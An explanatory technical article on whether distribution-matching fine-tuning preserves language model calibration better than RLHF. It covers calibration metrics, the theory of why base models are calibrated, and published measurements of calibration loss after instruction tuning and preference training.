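# Whether distribution-matching fine-tuning preserves language model calibration better than RLHF

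## What are calibration, RLHF and distribution-matching fine-tuning?

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, if a language model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers first train it on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, or train it further, to answer questions and follow instructions. The best-known fine-tuning method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model to produce outputs that people prefer, and it usually makes the model less well calibrated. Distribution-matching fine-tuning trains the model to produce outputs with the frequencies given by a specified target distribution. Some researchers expect this to harm calibration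 less, because training towards a whole distribution does not push all the probability onto one answer.

### Three kinds of confidence

Measuring calibration requires a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer was right. The judgment usually comes with the task. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), the confidence score is harder to obtain because a language model's confidence can be measured in several ways.

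Token-level calibration uses the model's next-token probabilities. It suits multiple-choice questions, where one token is the whole answer. If the model gives the letter B a probability of 0.8, its confidence in B is 0.8. Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers because the same answer can be worded in different ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the capital of France, to which a model might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.3 and "Lyon" 0.3. Its confidence that the capital is Paris is 0.7, the sum of the first two, although no single string has a probability above 0.4.

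To measure a model's semantic confidence, Nakkiran and colleagues sample many answers to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. They use another language model to reduce each answer to a short standard form, then group the answers that match. The semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. A model is semantically calibrated if, among the questions where this share is about 70%, the most common answer is right about 70% of the time. This depends on the set of questions as well as the model, so a model may be calibrated on trivia but not on mathematics.

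Verbalised confidence is a probability that the model writes out, as in "I am 80% sure". It is the only one of these numbers that a chatbot user normally sees. Because the model generates it as text, it need not match the probabilities from which the model generated the answer, and a model could write "80%" after every answer.

A result for one form of calibration therefore may not hold for another. If fine-tuning teaches a model to reply in full sentences, the probability of the bare string "Paris" drops to almost zero, while the share of samples that mean Paris may stay at 0.7. Fine-tuning on cautious prose could lower the model's stated confidence without changing its answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can have good token-level calibration and poor verbalised calibration, or the reverse, and they ask researchers to state which signal each evaluation tests.

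### Measuring calibration

The usual summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It gives 50 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 35 of those (70%) are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.6, and 30 of those (60%) are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first bin and 0 in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. All of this error is overconfidence, which a reliability diagram, a plot of accuracy against confidence for each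 bin, would show as a point below the diagonal.

A model can be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, even if its confidence scores don't help users decide which answers to check. The model in the example got 65 of the 100 answers right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 0.65, all of them would have fallen in one bin with an accuracy of 0.65, and the ECE would have been zero.

Proper scoring rules do not have this defect. Their expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probabilities. The Brier score is the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Log loss is the average of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. The scores for the 100 answers above, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

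| Confidence in the two groups of 50 | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (as in the example) | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.719 |
| 0.65 for every answer | 0 | 0.228 | 0.647 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 (the true frequencies) | 0 | 0.225 | 0.642 |

ECE is the same for the last two rows. Both proper scores are better for the true frequencies, but only slightly, because the two groups differ so little in accuracy. However, proper scores mix calibration with accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.10, as bad as the first row, but a Brier score of 0.10, far better than any in the table. Its log loss would reveal the problem, because log loss is infinite when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that happens. Since fine-tuning often raises accuracy, a better Brier score after fine-tuning does not show that calibration survived.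 Many papers also report AUROC, the probability that a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so inflating them all without changing their order leaves it the same.

The choice of confidence signal can matter as much as the choice of metric. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked five open instruction-tuned models for an answer and a stated probability on four question sets, which gave 20 settings. They then held each answer fixed and measured its token probability in different contexts. After the question alone, the token score averaged 0.149 and was below accuracy in 18 settings. After the prompt that had produced the answer, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20. The average ECE of the token score was nearly the same in both contexts (0.309 and 0.308), even though the score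 had changed from underconfident to overconfident. Changing the context also reversed whether stated or token confidence had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 settings, whereas changing how ECE was estimated made little difference. The effect was weaker in the base versions of the same models, so part of any difference in calibration before and after fine-tuning may come from the prompt.

### From base model to assistant

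Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict each next token in text, using the log loss just described. The result is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a base model continues its input instead of answering it, so it may well follow a question with a list of further questions.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses, again with log loss (also called cross-entropy). SFT on instructions is usually called instruction tuning.

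RLHF then adds human judgement. In the standard pipeline, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the SFT model writes several responses to a prompt and people rank or compare them. Developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score $r$, so that the scores predict which response people prefer. The common assumption is that people prefer response $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(y^+) - r(y^-))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the language model to raise its score. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $a$ the model from which it started, the quantity to maximise is the average over the model's own outputs $x$ of

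$$r(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(x)}{a(x)}.$$

The subtracted term penalizes moving away from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The reward measures what people like, which may include an answer's tone as well as its truth.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but does not need a separate reward model. It trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference point. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), DPO, unlike PPO, does not require the model to generate new responses during training. DPO still trains on human preferences, so it counts as a form of RLHF here.

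The most recent addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's output, for instance whether a math answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. In its simplest form, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

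Real pipelines run these stages in sequence. The open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Comparing a base model with the finished "instruct" model therefore measures the combined effect of all the stages. To find out which stage changed the calibration, a researcher needs the intermediate versions.

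### Distribution matching

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, contrast two approaches to fine-tuning. Reward maximisation pushes the model towards outputs with high scores. If nothing holds it back, the best solution is to put all probability on the top-scoring output, and they give the example of a model that avoids toxic language by producing one nonsensical but harmless sequence over and over. Distribution matching starts by writing down a target distribution,

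$$p(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Z},$$

where $P(x)$ is a non-negative score that the researcher can compute for any text $x$, and $Z$ is the sum of all the scores, which turns them into probabilities. Training then brings the model's distribution $\pi$ as close to $p$ as it can. A target can express things that a reward for a single text cannot. One example of theirs is the demand that half of all generated texts mention women: no individual text satisfies or violates it.

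"Close" normally means a small Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{\pi(x)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)}$$

Forward KL averages over the target distribution, so it penalizes a model for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under the target. Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs and penalizes those that the target makes unlikely. For example, a target might give probability 0.49 to each of two answers and 0.02 to a third. A narrow model gives 0.98 to one of the likely answers and 0.01 to each of the others, while a flat model gives each answer one third. Forward KL favors the flat model, at 0.32 against 1.58 for the narrow one, but reverse KL slightly favors the narrow model, at 0.63 against 0.68. Both divergences are zero only when the model equals the target,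 so the choice between them matters only to the extent that training falls short of an exact match.

The distribution-matching algorithms that Korbak and colleagues study minimise forward KL. So, in a sense, does SFT: minimising log loss on examples is the same as minimising the forward KL from the distribution that produced them, except that the developer holds samples from the target and no formula for it. RLHF turns out to have a target as well. Korbak and colleagues prove that maximising reward with the KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL to

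$$p(x) \propto a(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

the starting model reweighted by the exponential of the reward. They accordingly place penalised reinforcement learning somewhere between the two approaches. A comparison of distribution matching with RLHF is thus largely a comparison of targets and of ways to reach them, and the label on a method decides rather little.

The label "distribution-matching" does not guarantee calibration. A model could match the target about women exactly and still be as overconfident as before on history questions, because that target contains no information about which answers are true. Distribution matching yields calibrated answers only if the target is itself calibrated and training reaches it. Calibration therefore has to be measured, but papers on fine-tuning often measure output diversity, accuracy or the remaining divergence instead. Sanz-Guerrero and von der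 Wense also found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model releases, from GPT-5.5 to OLMo 3.

### Why it matters

The question matters because some proposals for safer AI depend on trustworthy probabilities. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely statements are to be true and pursues no goals of its own. They argue that maximum likelihood and ordinary reinforcement learning both allow a network to become overconfident by assigning all its probability to one of several equally good explanations. They want a training objective whose only global optimum is the correct conditional probability, and their candidates include GFlowNets, which learn to sample outputs in proportion to a reward. The guarantee of correct probabilities applies at the optimum, which finite computing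 power can only approach. In the short term, they plan to fine-tune an existing frontier model into a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm, which requires that the model's probabilities stay reliable through fine-tuning or that the new objective can correct them. In the long term, they plan to train from scratch. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also train from scratch, though they suggest fine-tuning a pretrained language model with their objective as a useful experiment. One reason for caution about starting from an existing model is that a language model's native probabilities describe which text is likely to come next, not how likely a claim is to be true, as LawZero, the research organisation behind the project, explains in its essay *The Case for Scientist AI*.

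## Why are pretrained language models calibrated?

A base model is trained to predict text, and its training objective does not measure whether answers are true. Surprisingly, its probabilities still often match how often it is right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) showed this for four Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, using the probability each model assigned to each lettered option in multiple-choice questions. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG-Bench and MMLU, two broad collections of test questions, and even on LogiQA, a set of logic problems that were hard for language models. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and improved further when the prompt included five solved examples. Accuracy and calibration error showed no visible correlation across the BIG-Bench tasks, so accuracy alone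 did not explain the models' calibration. RLHF versions of the same models looked badly miscalibrated, although a single temperature adjustment largely fixed this.

### How log loss rewards calibration

Pretraining minimizes log loss, a proper scoring rule, so a systematic gap between confidence and accuracy makes the loss higher than it needs to be. Suppose the answer is yes for only 60% of all the yes-or-no questions on which a forecaster gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. The forecaster's average log loss on these questions is 0.696. Giving 0.6 each time would lower it to 0.673. The forecaster can make this correction without learning anything new about any single question, by replacing every 0.7 with 0.6.

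Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, turn this observation into an equivalence. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a forecaster gives for case $x$, $y$ the outcome, and $\ell$ a loss whose expected value only the true probability minimises. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x))] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))]$$

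for every rule $\kappa$ that replaces one probability with another. The proof is short. Group the cases by the probability $v$ that the forecaster gave. If it is calibrated, the outcome happens with frequency $v$ in each group, and no other number has a lower expected loss. If it is not, replacing $v$ with the actual frequency lowers the loss.

A forecaster can meet this condition and still predict poorly, like the model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.65. Training can therefore produce a calibrated model without finding the best possible one. It only has to reach the point where relabelling the model's own probabilities would no longer improve its predictions.

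Training with a proper loss does not always produce a calibrated model. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with logistic regression, a simple model that fits an S-shaped curve. One class of points is spread evenly between −3 and 1 and the other between −1 and 3, so the true probability of the second class is 0 on the left, one half in the overlap and 1 on the right. An S-shaped curve cannot follow these steps, and the best-fitting one rises steadily through the overlap, where the true probability is constant, so it is miscalibrated. The model could instead predict one half everywhere and be perfectly calibrated, but its loss would be higher. Logistic regression cannot express the rule that would correct the curve. A deep network can express many such rules with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect a well-trained network to have learned them already.

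Calibration on new data also requires that no rule for adjusting the model's probabilities would lower its loss on that data, whereas training lowers the loss on the training data. Błasiok and colleagues think this explains why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated. Developers trained them until they fitted small datasets exactly, and their loss on new data diverged from their training loss. Language models learn from so much text, often in a single pass, that the two losses stay close. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models track the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while developers of classifiers track the error rate and often keep training as the held-out loss gets worse.

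### From tokens to meanings

This argument applies most directly to next-token probabilities, because pretraining adjusts them. Semantic confidence is harder to explain, because a model spreads it over many strings and never outputs it as a number. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument to semantic confidence in three steps, but fully prove only the first.

The proved step is an equivalence like the one above. Recall the model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.3 and "Lyon" 0.3, for a semantic confidence of 0.7. Suppose that on all questions where its confidence is 0.7, its top answer is right only 60% of the time. A correction can multiply the probability of every string that expresses the top answer by 0.643 and then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. "Paris" drops to 0.343 and "It's Paris" to 0.257, which together make 0.6, while "Lyon" rises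 to 0.4. The general form of this correction, for a string $z$ and a semantic confidence $c$, is

$$\tilde p(z) \propto \begin{cases} p(z)\,e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } z \text{ expresses the top answer} \\ p(z) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is any rule that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues call a model locally loss-optimal if no such correction lowers its expected log loss. They prove that a model is perfectly semantically calibrated on a distribution of questions and answers exactly when it is locally loss-optimal on that distribution. The reason is visible in the slope of the loss as one begins to apply $\tau$, which is

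$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(c)\,(c - \mathbf{1}_{\text{right}})\bigr],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{right}}$ is 1 if the top answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The slope is zero for every $\tau$ only if accuracy equals $c$ at each level of confidence. Because the loss is convex in these corrections, a point where it is flat in every direction is a minimum.

They also prove an approximate version, in which a correction could reduce the loss by an amount that grows at least with the square of the calibration error. With log loss, correcting an error of 0.1 could reduce the loss by at least 0.02 per answer, but for an error of 0.01 the reduction could be as little as 0.0002. Removing small errors therefore improves the training loss much less than removing large ones, so we should expect a base model to be nearly, but not perfectly, calibrated.

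Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that a pretrained base model is close to locally loss-optimal, meaning that no correction it could easily learn would reduce its loss by much. In support, they cite an earlier theorem showing that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, those corrections would barely improve the best network in a family of slightly larger ones. But ordinary training may not find that best network. The assumption is still fairly modest, because it allows the model to be far from optimal in every other respect.

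A language model writes one token at a time, so to apply the correction it has to adjust its first token according to where each choice is likely to lead. Suppose that three quarters of the answers that begin with "It's" go on to name Paris. Before rescaling, the correction above then multiplies the probability of "It's" by 0.73, which is between the 0.643 for "Paris" and the 1 for "Lyon". In general the factor is $1 + (e^{\tau(c)} - 1)\,g$, where $g$ is the probability that the model will end up giving its top answer after writing that token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can apply the correction if it has access to $c$ and $g$. The correction is therefore easy to represent, but it is still a conjecture that training would learn it.

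Together, the three steps predict that a base model should be semantically calibrated when it can estimate, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed over meanings. It can make this estimate without identifying the correct answer.

### Testing the prediction on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on base and instruct versions of open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school math), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level math), TriviaQA (factual questions) and SimpleQA (deliberately hard factual questions). They gave the models five solved examples in the prompt and told them to answer in one of three styles: a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or (for math only) chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. For each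 dataset, they sampled 50 responses to each of up to 10,000 questions. They measured calibration error with SmoothECE, a version of ECE that replaces the bins with a smooth average. With their settings, it behaves much like ordinary ECE with bins 0.05 wide.

The experiments produced more than 650 reliability diagrams. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or in a sentence. For the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the calibration error on OpenMathInstruct-2 was between 0.017 and 0.031 in both styles. The good calibration in the sentence style is good evidence for the theory, because the same answer can be worded as a sentence in many ways.

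Model size had little effect on semantic calibration. Even base models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated, but they measured the probabilities of option letters, and semantic calibration need not follow the same trend.

Another experiment tested the proposed mechanism more directly. Nakkiran and colleagues took five Qwen2.5 base models and trained LoRA adapters, small add-ons that leave the original weights unchanged, to give the final answer to GSM8K questions immediately. The adapters were trained to give each answer as often as it appeared in the model's own sampled responses. Across the 15 combinations of model and response style, calibration error tended to be higher where the adapter fell further short of matching these frequencies.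 The adapters fell furthest short for chain-of-thought and for the smallest model's full-sentence responses, where calibration error was also high. Training the adapters didn't require the correct answers, so the test predicts calibration without measuring accuracy, but it covers only one dataset and one model family.

### What post-training changes

The link between calibration and local loss optimality holds only for proper losses, so the argument gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A well-calibrated instruct model would not contradict the argument, so its prediction about post-training is weaker than its prediction about base models.

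Many of the instruct models tested were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. For the three Qwen3 models above, the instruct versions' calibration error on OpenMathInstruct-2 ranged from 0.10 to 0.95, depending on the style. An error of 0.95 is possible only if a model's samples almost all agree on an answer that is almost always wrong, so it may be partly due to how these models respond to the prompt. Most instruct models have also had several kinds of training. Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the miscalibration to "RL instruction-tuning" in the 2025 version of their paper, but their ICLR 2026 abstract refers more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures".

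The most informative comparison is between three models that share one origin: the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1; zephyr-7b-sft-full, which went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on instructions; and zephyr-7b-dpo-full, which went through both SFT and DPO. Nakkiran and colleagues gave them the same questions in the same styles, except that the base model has no chain-of-thought result on OpenMathInstruct-2 because it failed to finish its answers within the length limit. They chart the errors and describe the DPO model as significantly miscalibrated and the base and SFT models as better calibrated.

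The result fits the theory, since pretraining and SFT both minimise log loss on text. DPO also uses a log loss, but applies it to predicting which of two responses people prefer. That loss does not penalise a gap between the model's confidence in an answer and its accuracy. The data also changed, because DPO trains on preference pairs and SFT trains on single responses. The comparison therefore suggests that the preference stage caused most of the damage to calibration in this lineage, but it does not show which part of that stage was responsible. It also does not show that SFT is always safe, since a model can overfit a small set of examples even with a proper loss.

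Differences in accuracy complicate all comparisons of calibration between models. A model whose samples always agree has a confidence of 1, so its calibration error equals its error rate, the largest calibration error an overconfident model can have at that accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, among overconfident models, calibration error was related to accuracy only through this upper limit. Yang and colleagues (2026) concluded more generally in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that raw calibration scores are not a robust way to compare models, and that a fair comparison has to take accuracy into account.

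### Why chain-of-thought can break calibration

Chain-of-thought reasoning, like post-training, can break semantic calibration. A base model that reasons through a hard math problem usually cannot predict its final answer before it starts, so the condition for calibration fails even though the model's weights are unchanged. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were poorly calibrated on both math datasets when they used chain-of-thought. For the three Qwen3 base models, calibration error on OpenMathInstruct-2 rose to between 0.20 and 0.23. Math itself was not the cause, because the same models were well calibrated on the same dataset when they answered immediately.

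The base models were underconfident in this setting because of how the method counts answers. If 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the same answer and the other 20 contain various mistakes, the semantic confidence is 0.6. But if the most common answer is right on nearly every such question, accuracy is close to 1. This pattern was typical on GSM8K. Instruct models that used chain-of-thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2. A fair test of fine-tuning must therefore hold the response style fixed. If the base model answers immediately and the fine-tuned model reasons first, the difference in calibration could come from the reasoning alone.

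### Limits of base-model calibration

The theory strictly covers only the distribution on which the model was trained, and models aren't pretrained on a single benchmark such as GSM8K. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining data is broad enough for a model to behave as if it had been trained on each test set. The model must also be able to tell the test sets apart. Otherwise, it could be overconfident on trivia and underconfident on math but still appear calibrated on average.

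Outside its training distribution, a model can keep much of its ability to distinguish easy questions from hard ones but assign the wrong probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues used log loss to train their 52-billion-parameter model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. After training on trivia questions, its predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On arithmetic problems, they still separated the questions the model could answer from those it could not, with an AUROC of 0.928, but the Brier score was 0.194. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training lowered the Brier score to 0.042. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, the trivia-trained model gave uniformly low probabilities and was very poorly calibrated.

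Calibration also depends on the prompt format. Kadavath and colleagues got the best calibration when the prompt listed all the options and the model answered with a letter. Calibration was worse in the default BIG-Bench format, where the model has to write out the chosen option. When they replaced the last option in MMLU questions with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse. Even the largest model was biased against choosing that option, and 20 solved examples did not help. When they asked whether a proposed answer was true or false, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. It had more difficulty judging its own answers. Without examples in the prompt, it gave most of them a probability of being true close to 50%.

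The theory also predicts calibration only for the model's confidence in its most likely answer, not full calibration across all possible answers. Full calibration would require corrections that depend on the whole distribution over answers, and Nakkiran and colleagues think there are too many such corrections for a model to learn. The second most likely answer might therefore have a misleading probability even in a model that passes every test described here. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test verbalised confidence.

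The last limit is that log loss compares the model with text people wrote, so it rewards matching how often people give an answer, whether or not the answer is true. On trivia, frequency and truth usually agree because most written answers are right. They can diverge on datasets such as TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test TruthfulQA, but they expect models to behave differently on it. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA when the model could see the answer options, but they warn that their analysis does not distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say".

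The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning on samples from a target distribution. If the target gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, a model that matches it perfectly will be 90% confident in that answer.

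## How much calibration do instruction tuning and RLHF cost?

The best-known measurement comes from OpenAI, which published calibration plots for GPT-4 before and after post-training (all the training that follows pretraining) when it released the model in 2023. OpenAI tested both versions on a subset of MMLU and used the probabilities of the option letters as confidence. ECE rose from about 0.007 to about 0.074, which means the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from less than one percentage point to about seven. This is a tenfold increase, but from a very low starting point and for one model on one test.

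Most later comparisons use open-weight models, whose developers often publish both the base and tuned versions. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared Meta's Llama-2-70B with its chat version and concluded that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of the model's own probabilities. RLHF also reduced the accuracy gained by skipping the questions the model was least sure about. With semantic confidence estimated from 10 sampled answers to each question, the chat model's ECE was 0.151 on TriviaQA, 0.266 on SciQ (science exam questions) and 0.405 on TruthfulQA. RLHF may not be responsible for all of the error on TruthfulQA, since even a base model may confidently repeat common misconceptions.

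### Training or the chat format?

People normally use a tuned model through a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant. Researchers usually test base models without one, so a simple before-and-after comparison changes both the model and the prompt. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the two changes by testing each base model with a plain prompt, then its tuned version with both the same plain prompt and its chat template. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of three families (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3) and read the probabilities of the option letters on MMLU. The ECE values were as follows.

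| Model | Base, plain prompt | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Mean | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that tuning raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points and that the chat template added another 2.74 points. In relative terms, the mean error more than tripled. Training accounts for about five sixths of the total increase, so the chat template alone can't explain why tuned models are miscalibrated.

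Accuracy rose over the same steps, by 3.7 points with tuning and another 1.1 with the chat template. The mean Brier score still worsened, from 0.153 to 0.217 and then 0.232, so the loss of calibration must have outweighed the gain in accuracy. If the gap between confidence and accuracy is all overconfidence, the tuned models in their normal chat format averaged about 95% confidence in their chosen answers and were right about 73% of the time.

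The averages hide a wide spread. From the base model to the tuned model with its template, ECE rose by 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and by 0.36 for Gemma 3 4B. In all three families, the smaller model lost more calibration than the larger one. Gemma 3 4B got 42% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.42, so its confidence must have been close to 1 on nearly every answer, right or wrong. It had almost no calibration left to lose. (The paper describes its scores as covering all four options, but this model's Brier score of 0.416 is possible at 58% accuracy only if the score covers just the chosen answer.)

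To find out why the template matters, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. They placed each of the four options in either the assistant's message or the user's message and asked the tuned model how confident it was in that option. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the word "true" when the model was asked whether the answer was true, a percentage stated by the model, and a phrase it chose from a seven-step scale running from "very low" to "very high". When the answer was in the assistant's message, confidence was on average 16, 18 and 27 percentage points higher, respectively, and ECE was higher by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26.

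The researchers call this an "ownership bias". Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, would have the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. The researchers chose the answers, so the model had not produced most of the ones it was overconfident in. The bias therefore seems to depend on where an answer appears in the conversation, regardless of whether the model would have given it. The same pattern appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options, where the average increase in ECE ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. Moving an answer from one message to the other can change ECE by about as much as tuning did in the table, so two careful studies of the same tuned model could report quite different losses of calibration.

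### Does the damage extend to stated confidence?

A tuned model's token probabilities may be misleading even when the probabilities it states in its answers are still informative. Tian and colleagues found some support for this when they asked RLHF models to write a probability along with each answer, and compared these stated probabilities with the confidence estimated from repeated samples. In one version of the prompt, the model gave a single guess. In another, it gave four, each with a probability, and the researchers used the most probable one. The ECE values for two of the models were as follows.

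| Model and questions | Repeated samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat, TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat, SciQ | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat, TruthfulQA | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.231 |

Stated confidence usually had lower ECE than confidence estimated from samples, often by half or more when the model considered four answers. An exception was Claude 1, an early Anthropic model, whose ECE on SciQ was slightly higher when it stated a probability for a single guess (0.265) than when its confidence was estimated from samples (0.216). On TriviaQA, Llama-2-70B-chat's stated confidence had lower ECE but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and its Brier score after temperature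 scaling was 0.186, compared with 0.156 for samples. Part of the improvement in ECE may therefore come from stated probabilities that cluster near the model's average accuracy.

These results compare two kinds of confidence within tuned models, so they cannot show whether tuning harmed stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared tuned models with their bases, using the same three ways of asking about an answer and the same six pairs of models. With the plain prompt, the tuned model had a higher ECE than its base in all 18 comparisons. Mean ECE rose from 0.39 to 0.55 for percentages and from 0.10 to 0.27 for the probability of "true". The chat template had a less consistent effect here, raising mean ECE for all three methods but lowering ECE in 6 of the 18 cases.

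The percentages look far worse here than in the table above because the task was harder. Tian and colleagues asked a model about an answer it had just given, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option, including the three wrong ones. The second test therefore measures how readily a model rejects a wrong answer as much as how certain it is about a right one. Only a quarter of the options are correct, so a model that replies "90%" each time has an ECE of 0.65. Many of the tuned models came close to this. With the answers in the assistant's message, their average confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, instead of 100%.

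*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) isolated the last stage of training by comparing two SFT models with versions that had then been through RLHF, using PPO for Llama-3-8B and DPO for Tulu-2-7B. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the models' stated confidence was more inflated after RLHF. Tian and colleagues' finding that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities is therefore compatible with RLHF having worsened both, if it worsened the token probabilities more.

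### Sensitivity to wording

Tuning can also make confidence less useful in ways other than overconfidence. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version when the same question was worded differently. They took 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, and sampled 12 answers to each question. They converted the answers into vectors representing their meaning and used the vectors' total variance as the model's uncertainty. They then calculated AUROC, counting low uncertainty as high confidence.

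When all 12 samples came from one wording, the base model had an AUROC of 0.875 on TriviaQA and 0.778 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.792 and 0.681 for the chat model. With two samples from each of six paraphrases, the base model's scores hardly changed (0.881 and 0.779), but the chat model's rose to 0.836 and 0.731, closing about half of the gap between the two models.

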